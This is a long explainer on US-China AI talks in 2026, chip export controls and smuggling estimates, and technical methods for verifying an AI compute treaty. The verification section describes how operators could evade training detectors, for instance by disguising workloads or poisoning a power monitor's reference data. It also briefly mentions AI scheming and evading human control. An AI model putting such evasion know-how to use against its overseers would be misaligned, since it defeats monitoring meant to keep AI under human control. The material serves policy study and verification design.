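Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. Whether they kept September's promise of an exchange depends on whether the presidents' conversation counts as one.

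The accounts of that conversation differ in emphasis. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what the minimum should be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the US opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Xi asked the two countries to address the technology's security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that the two sides would draw up an "action plan" covering the relationship as a whole, not AI specifically.

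The most concrete claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. The interview, covered by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains at least two versions of that understanding: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

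The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. Neither defines "involved", so an officer who spent two seconds approving an AI's recommendation could satisfy both. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that, more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

### Chips and the talks

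Throughout 2026, the two governments discussed AI safety while fighting over AI hardware. Around the time of the Beijing summit, the US Commerce Department reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips each. American rules required the chips to pass through the US for testing, and Beijing worried that someone could tamper with them on the way. Few sales followed. In November, Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" from China to its wish to build its own chips.

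On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the presidents met.

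Analysts disagree about whether chips belong in the AI talks. Fudan University calls them the test of both sides' sincerity that is easiest to verify, and expects progress through gradual, technical consultations rather than one comprehensive relaxation of chip restrictions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that the US should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in exchange for chips, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

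Sheehan's point applies best to work that outsiders cannot easily judge, such as how carefully a company tests its models. It applies less to a duty that inspectors could check, such as declaring a data centre, which is worth having whatever the motive. Any settlement on the scale of Plan A would have to involve chips, because the plan involves counting and inspecting them. Placing the dialogue inside the trade talks makes an exchange involving chips easier to arrange, but also makes it easier for a tariff dispute to halt the safety work.

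### What analysts propose next

Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two share what they learn. They would start with tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build stronger models, so Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the US should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it.

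The talks would also give each side a better idea of how seriously the other takes the danger. Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe a Chinese promise to test for some risk, but he thinks a long technical conversation reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. This could correct a mistaken belief that the other country is racing recklessly, though it could not detect a covert project, since officials who understood a risk might still hide such a project.

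The Center for American Progress listed five results to aim for in the September talks. Washington and Beijing have achieved the first, an "AI red phone", at least on paper. They have also promised further meetings, but not the proposed working group on slowing the most advanced AI development. They have published no definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, no declaration that both will share research on controlling AI, and no joint presidential statement on losing control of it.

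The research proposal is a narrow version of Plan A's transparency rule. It covers techniques for aligning and controlling AI, but not the algorithms that make models more capable, so the US would give away much less of its lead. The think tank argues that publishing these techniques could be worthwhile even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers might use them to make their own models safer.

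The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by the state broadcaster, China Central Television. Many observers took the post as a statement of Beijing's conditions. In it, the broadcaster asked the US to separate such threats from ordinary technological competition and to prove that any rules would bind American companies first. Kokotajlo similarly suggests that the US regulate its own companies first.

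According to the think tank, Washington has already partly met it. In 2026 the US government restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, while its framework for testing new models exempted Chinese models that anyone can download. But the framework is secret, so Chinese officials can hardly match its rules.

Chinese scholars tend to start from the principle of human control. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun recommends persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, taking it to the United Nations, and later extending it to other strategic weapons. He also recommends that experts break down nuclear systems and crisis scenarios into steps to find where AI adds danger. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published the collection, worries that one government could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, which is the problem an incident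 channel addresses.

Much of the preparation for such ideas happens in unofficial talks. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, and continued while the official dialogue was stalled. They have also produced three reports on terminology, which matters because the two governments use different names for the technology.

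### How the record compares with the scenarios

| Part of a settlement | In the scenarios | Between the US and China by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency channel | A presidential hotline in "Diplomacy" | Agreed in September 2026; no public rules for its use |
| Sharing of safety methods | Open research in Plan A | Exchanges on testing expected; no published arrangement |
| Human control of weapons | Plan A, until about 2040 | Nuclear use, since 2024; other military action only in Bessent's account |
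| Count of chips | Each country declares its compute in Plan A | None |
| Limits on AI development or release | A halt and then a rising ceiling in Plan A; limits on public release in "Diplomacy" | None |
| Inspection | Foreign auditors in data centres in Plan A | None |
| Penalties | Destruction of the other side's chips in Plan A | None |

"Diplomacy" is the closest match to what has happened. Its hotline follows the Nova affair of late 2027, while the real hacking incidents and the agreement on a channel came more than a year earlier. The fictional presidents later use their hotline to negotiate limits on what companies may release, but the real governments have announced no plan to discuss such limits.

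The tightening of export controls resembles *AI 2027*, although in that scenario it follows failed talks. The real talks have not failed, but they have avoided the hard questions, and each government can still believe it will do better by racing.

The last stage of Plan A gives AIs the final say over launching nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi ruled out in Lima. This conflict would not arise for more than a decade on Plan A's timetable, but the principle of human control would be hard to abandon if both countries had spent those years promoting it at the United Nations.

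The incident channel could be useful sooner, depending on what the two sides report through it. Bessent has described one through which each side would promptly report serious incidents involving its own models. Such a report is easier to believe than the American warning about DeepCent-2 in *AI 2027*, because a government gains little by inventing an embarrassing failure of its own. But the embarrassment may also lead a government not to report a real failure, and the other side currently has no way to find out.

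Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce still undecided.

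## Finding the chips and limiting secret projects

A deal that limits AI by limiting compute has to start by counting chips, which the US and China have not yet discussed in public. A cap on training does little if one side can train on chips that the other doesn't know about. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move all of these chips into data centres that each side can audit.

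### Controlling new chips

New AI chips are the easier part because only a few manufacturers can produce them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China. Nvidia in the US and Huawei in China design such chips. Under Plan A, the two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to the factories to make sure they complied.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes rules under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their government and accept inspections, and anyone who wanted to resell chips would need further permission. The essay compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which cover factories and pharmacies and cause a lot of paperwork without turning the country into a police state.

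Some similar rules already exist. In January 2026, under its policy of selling certain chips to China, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check who their customers are, certify the physical security of the sites where the chips will go, and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. The main new idea in Plan A is that the US and China would inspect each other's supply chains.

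Friedman thinks the plan takes other countries' cooperation for granted. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each have some control over chip production, and they would bargain for security guarantees, exemptions and a share of the profits. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Involving these countries makes the negotiations harder, but once they have joined, a deal could control supply at more points.

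### Finding the chips that already exist

Plan A estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most of them are in data centres that can be as large as small cities and use as much electricity as a power station produces. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Investigators would trace the remaining chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

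Electricity use is a good clue for finding large sites. At the rate of power use in *AI 2027*, half a million H100-equivalents would draw about 400 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. Electricity use becomes a less reliable clue over time because newer chips do more computing with the same power.

The 98.5% figure implies a hidden share of 1.5%, slightly worse than the pessimistic end of the range estimated in Plan A. Plan A's modelling assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence of cheating.

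Astral Codex Ten applies the same figure to China alone and concludes that the US could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. This is a much stronger claim, because if China owned a tenth of the world's compute, 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of China's own chips.

China would have the same worry about the US. A country with 70% of the world's compute could hide 1% of the world total by leaving out only one in 70 of its own chips.

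Friedman argues that the whole system would depend on each side's first declaration, which the other would have to take on trust. Inspectors can confirm that the listed chips exist, but they can't tell from the list whether it is complete. He also notes that Plan A allows about three years to bring roughly 99% of the world's compute under the deal, although the project's own review found that some of the work needed for physical inspection and reliable reporting had not started or was behind schedule.

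### What chip smuggling reveals

To judge whether a declaration is complete, the other side needs its own estimate of the total. Analysts outside government have tried to estimate China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the work Chinese AI companies appear to be doing. A colleague had published an estimate of 2.7 million the day before, based on shipments, smuggling reports, Chinese production and access to Western cloud services. The estimate from workloads involved a lot of guesswork, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems.

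Smuggling is among the largest uncertainties. American export controls have barred the sale of the best AI chips to China since 2022, but many have arrived anyway. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

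Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that had gone missing from legitimate supply chains, according to indictments and news reports, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated sales on China's grey market by multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each one sold. The two methods gave fairly similar medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

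However, the 90% confidence range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed investigators catch about a quarter of all smuggling, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows what investigators can and can't learn from sales records. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. The records don't show where the other 50,000 or so are, or whether any reached China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit in Washington that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's complex ownership may include ties to China. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that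 went to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth only $13.4 million, enough to buy a few hundred H100s.

Plan A projects about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. The table compares several quantities of hidden chips with that total.

| Hidden chips | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total in early 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret project in the branch of Plan A where China cheats | 500,000 | 0.25% |
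| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025, median estimate | 660,000 | 0.33% |
| What China could divert, Plan A's median before allowing for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025, high estimate | 1.6 million | 0.8% |
| Everything outside the 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% |

Smugglers may therefore already have moved more compute into China than Plan A's secret project would use. Much of it probably runs openly in Chinese data centres, and a deal would reveal some of it. But the uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the size of that project. An American intelligence agency might have better figures than Epoch AI, but it would need much better ones to notice half a million missing chips.

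### MIRI's stricter limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, would allow far fewer unmonitored chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft of a treaty led by the US and China. The treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility.

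The draft would also ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low. GPT-4 took about 20 times the upper limit to train, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times.

The limit on chips supports the limits on training because someone with a small unmonitored cluster could exceed them only slowly. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

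Scher and colleagues would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records and mandatory reporting with intelligence work, electricity monitoring, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They reject the easier option of monitoring only new chips until the old ones are a negligible share of the total. They think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's supply.

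Plan A mostly measures hidden chips as a share of all chips rather than as an absolute number, but the two measures suit different dangers. If the US fears that China will use a secret AI to overpower it, the share matters, because America's own declared AIs would help to defend it. If the fear is that a secret project will build a misaligned superintelligence that nobody can control, the number matters most, because the project needs enough hidden chips to build one. Increasing the number of declared chips reduces the hidden share without removing any hidden chips.

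### A treaty the Soviet Union broke

A government that set out to break a treaty could hide more than chip smugglers, who are mostly private traders out for profit. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines, ran much of it.

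In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the real cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

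An AI deal should be harder to break in this way. The convention had no inspectors, and biological laboratories can be small and use equipment that also has peaceful purposes, whereas AI chips come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. The Soviet case is more worrying for methods that rely on people. Scher and colleagues think whistleblowers and interviews could expose banned AI research, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. For more than 15 years, the Soviet Union hid the scale of a programme that employed at least that many people.

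Suspicion of the US may have helped keep the Soviet programme going. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, believed that the US had a secret programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found that it didn't. Mutual inspections might therefore prevent some cheating as well as detect it, because a government that can see its rival complying has less reason to break the rules in self-defence.

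### How slow a secret project would be

Plan A accepts that some chips will stay hidden but argues that they would be too few to matter for a long time. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. Declared AI research uses about half of the world total, which gives it 200 times as much compute as the secret project.

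Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed in *AI 2027* that a cluster with 5% of the compute would do research about 5% as fast. By that rule, the secret project would work at 0.5% of the declared world's full speed, so it would need 200 years to make the progress the declared world could make in one.

The rule probably makes the project look too slow. Companies duplicate one another's work, and a project with few chips would run its most promising experiments first. If research speed instead rose with the square root of compute, the secret project would work at about 7% of full speed and need 14 years to make a year's progress. This is only an illustration, but it fits the AI Futures Project's estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The gap is also smaller if the project is compared with one company instead of the whole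 world. Before the deal, each leading AI company would have had about 30 times as much compute as the secret project.

The project might also have trouble replacing worn-out chips. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread on LessWrong suggested that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project lasting a decade would need replacements from factories where inspectors were present. It would also struggle to use the declared AIs for secret research, because monitors would be watching how people used them.

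Plan A begins about a year before AI can take over the coding work in AI research. If the deal came later, the hidden chips could run AIs that did the research themselves, and the secret project could move much faster.

The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 10% chance that a secret project will build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being caught. It considers the deal nearly five times as likely to collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. The penalties for being caught might also discourage a government from trying.

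### Better algorithms shrink the gap

The compute needed to build a given AI falls as researchers find more efficient algorithms, but all of this assumes that it stays fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability would need 216 times less compute after three years. A secret project that knew the new algorithms could then use a two-hundredth of the declared research compute to match what had taken all of it three years earlier.

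Recent evidence suggests that algorithms matter even more than many people thought. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The ban on open models in the "Diplomacy" scenario starts at 10²⁷, so it would not have applied to these models even if Anthropic had released them openly.

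Plan A's 500,000 hidden chips, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days. A secret project could therefore copy a frontier model of 2026 quickly if it had the full recipe. Finding the recipe takes much longer, because companies run many experiments before they train the final model. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This supports the view that a project short of chips would be slow to discover new algorithms by itself, but it might get them from other developers instead.

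Scher and colleagues use an older, lower estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year. The next table shows how long a 200-fold compute gap would last at each rate, with and without regulation that made progress take twice as long.

| Progress in algorithms | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher estimate | 6-fold | 3.0 |
| Lower estimate | 3-fold | 4.8 |
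| Higher estimate, at half speed | 2.4-fold | 5.9 |
| Lower estimate, at half speed | 1.7-fold | 9.6 |

The gap would last ten years only if the compute needed fell by no more than about 1.7-fold a year. To keep it to that rate, regulators would have to make the same progress take about twice as long if the lower estimate is right, and more than three times as long if the higher one is.

These figures may overstate the danger from small projects, because some algorithms bring large gains only in very large training runs. A participant in the LessWrong thread estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. But progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once.

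Better algorithms would also weaken Plan A's case for leaving ordinary computers alone. According to Astral Codex Ten, training one frontier model would now take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could secretly harness. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year for three years, training an equally capable model would take less than 0.05% of them. Linking that many ordinary devices would still be very difficult, and the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Plan A would tax consumer chips or have manufacturers redesign them if production approached twice its current level, but more efficient algorithms could make even the current level dangerous.

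### Whether a deal can slow algorithms down

MIRI's draft would ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence, while allowing narrower projects such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues say they are not enthusiastic about banning research but see no alternative. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip within three years to give the same protection, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

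Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress without secrecy. It expects companies to spend less on finding new algorithms if they have to publish them, since competitors could use the results at once. Governments would also ban techniques they considered unsafe and encourage companies to make progress by using more chips. Chips are easier to control than algorithms because inspectors can count them, whereas any secret project can use an algorithm once it is published.

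Participants in the LessWrong thread argued at length about whether this would work. One feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on sharing such knowledge, like those on nuclear weapons research. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about such an algorithm, each could secretly use it and neither could be sure that the other hadn't.

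Another objection was that publication might speed up research. Many researchers like to publish, so companies that let them would find it easier to recruit. A podcast host who joined the thread said that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, found this argument compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

The most detailed criticism of regulation was a short story. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, but the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has only 200 employees, and they are busy with complaints that a European AI is biased against minorities and that a computing cluster in the ocean is harming fish. By the time they raise the matter with India, European and American companies have copied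 the technique. A month later, researchers find signs that the technique makes AIs more likely to scheme, and the president has to persuade other leaders to give it up.

The story's author doubted that regulation of this kind could cut the pace of progress by more than half. If that guess is right, the table suggests that Plan A's secret project would stay behind for a decade on the lower estimate of algorithmic progress but catch up in about six years on the higher one.

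Some participants would rather control hardware, which is easier to find and destroy than ideas. One proposed letting algorithms improve while severely limiting the chip supply, and thought this could gain 15–30 years in many cases. Kaplan's remark about research compute partly supports this, because companies with fewer chips would run fewer experiments.

The story's author wanted to go further and destroy the chip factories, the machines that equip them and a large share of existing chips. If the deal then broke down, it might take 10–20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. The AI Futures Project answered that this could be at least as good as Plan A, but that it would also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips might become dominant if most others had been destroyed, whereas it would have little influence in a world with hundreds of millions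 of chips. The story's author thought that spies would probably find such a project first. The AI Futures Project has models of AI progress and of secret sites, but did not think it was obvious how the two approaches would compare.

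## Checking what declared chips compute

Once a country has declared its chips, its rival needs to know what they are being used for, and inspectors can't tell by looking. A chip used to train a forbidden model sits in the same kind of rack, with the same cables and cooling, as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors can count chips and read serial numbers, but the operator can load different software as soon as the inspectors leave.

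An appendix to AI 2027 rates a moratorium on using AI chips as the most reliable of its four verification methods, because inspectors only have to check that the chips stay off. But both countries would lose the use of the chips. Under any less drastic deal, inspectors have to tell permitted from forbidden work on running chips.

Many proposals try to distinguish training a model from inference, which is running the finished model to get answers. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, Cankaya argues that this distinction is too coarse. A country could train nothing new and still break a deal by using an approved model for a banned purpose, such as fraud or covert propaganda. *AI 2027* illustrates the problem, since thousands of finished copies of Agent-4 do most of OpenBrain's research, and running them is inference. To enforce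 a rule against such uses, a verifier would need to know which model is running and what people are asking it to do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification at known data centres into two tasks. The verifier must confirm that the declared computing happened as the operator described it, and that it accounts for everything the chips did.

The second task resembles bookkeeping. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can prove how it used 99% of them, 72,000 chip-hours remain, equal to 100 chips running all month. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that is about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a quarter of the largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. But the unexplained 1% at a hundred such sites would total more computing than was used to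 train GPT-4.

### Functions on the chip

AI chips already contain some security features that could help. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing keeps a program's data hidden even from the machine's owner. With further work, a chip could keep a signed log of its activity, which the other side would analyse without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method.

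Each chip would sign its log records with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and anyone who extracted the key could sign false records. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that existing chips are secure enough to keep out a well-funded state. Countries might have to replace many of the chips they already own.

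The same key could help prove where a chip is. Several servers in known places send the chip a message, and each measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from within 500 kilometres. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. But a smuggler who had extracted the key could leave a small device at the declared address to answer in the chip's place.

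American politicians first became interested in location checks as a way to stop smuggling. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require them for export-controlled chips. In an AI deal, the checks would help show that declared chips had stayed in their data centres, but not what the chips were computing.

Chips also report their own power use, temperature and memory traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used these readings to look for training. Its data covered 93 training workloads, including 59 that the researchers had disguised as inference or ordinary computing. The method was about 98% accurate overall, but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. The readings also come from hardware that the operator controls, so an operator who could falsify them could hide training without disguising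 the workload.

### Sensors on the power supply

A verifier can measure a chip's power use with a meter on its power cable, without relying on the chip itself. During large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, using a lot of power, then pause to exchange results, using less. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has a less regular pattern because users' requests arrive at all times and vary in length.

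*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) noted that classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. It also warned that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Several research groups have since tried to fool such classifiers.

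In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied a meter on a whole facility's power supply. Their method follows the rhythm of training even when it speeds up or slows down, and needs only two readings a second. With five minutes of data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight disguises they tried, the only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree.

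The strongest form of this disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, an operator using the disguise needed 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model, so a detector can slow cheating even if it misses some of it.

All the power data in this study came from a simulation, and data from real data centres could be harder to interpret. The full-day test also wrongly flags an honest operator one time in a thousand, so if the two countries monitored a thousand sites, they would get about one false alarm a day.

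A month later, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a real chip, an Nvidia H200, with a sensor clamped around its power cable. Kimpson recorded the chip doing permitted work and set an alarm for anything that looked different, instead of teaching a detector to recognise training. The verifier therefore doesn't need to guess how an operator might cheat. The alarm caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary inference, usually within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

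An operator who secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the reference recording can cause the monitor to accept training. In Kimpson's test, 18 five-second samples of training, 90 seconds in total, were enough to spoil a set of 340 samples used to adjust the alarm. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training entirely and gave no sign of a fault. It still caught ordinary training more than 99% of the time, so a routine check would not have exposed the problem. Leaving a permitted activity out of the recording altogether is easier to notice, because the alarm then goes off constantly.

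These results are promising, but they come from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a model with a trillion. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adjusted the disguise to defeat it, as a government would.

### Limits on the links between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical, so that the verifier has less to detect. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging huge updates to its weights, whereas chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into small groups of chips, keep the fast connections within each group, and allow only a slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips and consider the idea especially promising. It requires physical access to the data centre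 but no access to the operator's code, and slightly modified versions of existing equipment would probably be enough.

To see why this works, suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, and each group may send out at most ten megabytes a second. Sending one full update would take about 28 hours, but the same connection could carry more than two million words of text a second.

Cheaters would respond by sending smaller updates less often. If they compressed each update a hundredfold, the 28 hours would fall to 17 minutes. Researchers have trained models over slow connections this way, though not at frontier scale. The limit also does nothing about small models that fit within a single group, or about an approved model doing forbidden research. And it would hinder some legitimate uses, since an AI that generates video sends out far more data than one that writes text.

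Plan A would add memory wipes, in which operators periodically erase everything a rack of chips has stored and reload only approved models. A secret training run would then lose any progress that had not been sent out before the wipe. In an early test by Amodo, a British engineering firm, a provable wipe took about a day, which is too long for chips meant to serve customers.

### Recording the traffic and re-running samples

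The most informative method, which is central to Plan A's scheme, is to record what goes in and out of the chips and then repeat some of the computation. Cankaya describes how this could be done without revealing the operator's secrets.

An optical splitter on the cable copies the data passing through to a device called a network tap. Without interpreting the data, the tap calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data and that nobody can turn back into the original. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer room on the site. If the data doesn't produce the same hash, the operator fails the check. If it does, computers in the room repeat the computation with the model the operator declared and compare the results.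 They also check whether the model and its use were allowed. Normally, only a verdict leaves the room.

The operator can't know in advance which segments of a run the verifier will choose, so a small random sample is enough. If 1% of the segments in a long run are falsely declared, a verifier who checks 300 of them has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, because the chance that all 300 are accurate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance of detection hardly depends on the total length of the run.

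| Share of segments that are false | Chance of detection with 300 re-runs | With 3,000 | With 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Even the lower detection rates could deter a government that cares about its reputation. An operator who faced a 26% chance of detection every month would have a 97% chance of being caught within a year. Cankaya points out that the verifier only has to catch a secret cheat once.

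The calculation assumes that the verifier picks segments at random after the operator has committed to the hashes, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposed a false segment only half the time, the chance that 300 re-runs would catch an operator who falsifies 1% of segments would fall from 95% to 78%. The calculation also assumes that the record is complete. A chip that does secret work and sends the results through a cable without a tap would produce no segment to test, so inspectors would have to check the wiring and guard the building.

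Honest segments must also pass, which is hard to guarantee because chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. If one honest segment in a thousand failed to match, 300 re-runs would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Software can keep the additions in the same order, and Cankaya cites a system called Verde that gets identical results from several types of Nvidia chip. But some faults will remain, and a cheat could blame a failed check on one of them. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, with progressively more disclosure until they know whether it came from an error or a violation.

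Taps are further from deployment than the simplicity of the idea suggests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents only a schematic design for a gateway that would record all traffic into and out of a data centre. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic unanswered engineering questions about tapping the fastest links between chips, including whether the light would need amplifying after the split and whether factories could make enough of the equipment.

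### A sealed box around the chip

The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), combines several of these functions in one device. *AI 2027*'s appendix refers to it as the kind of mechanism the scenario's AIs plan to use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor.

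That position would let it combine records from thousands of boxes into a single statement, such as that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run above some size unless the operator had a licence. The chip's owner might set the rules, or several governments might have to approve them. Chips could stop working unless they installed an update every three months, which would let governments change the rules as AI changed.

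If someone tried to open the box, sensors would trigger it to erase its secret keys, so it could no longer sign claims. The box could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it.

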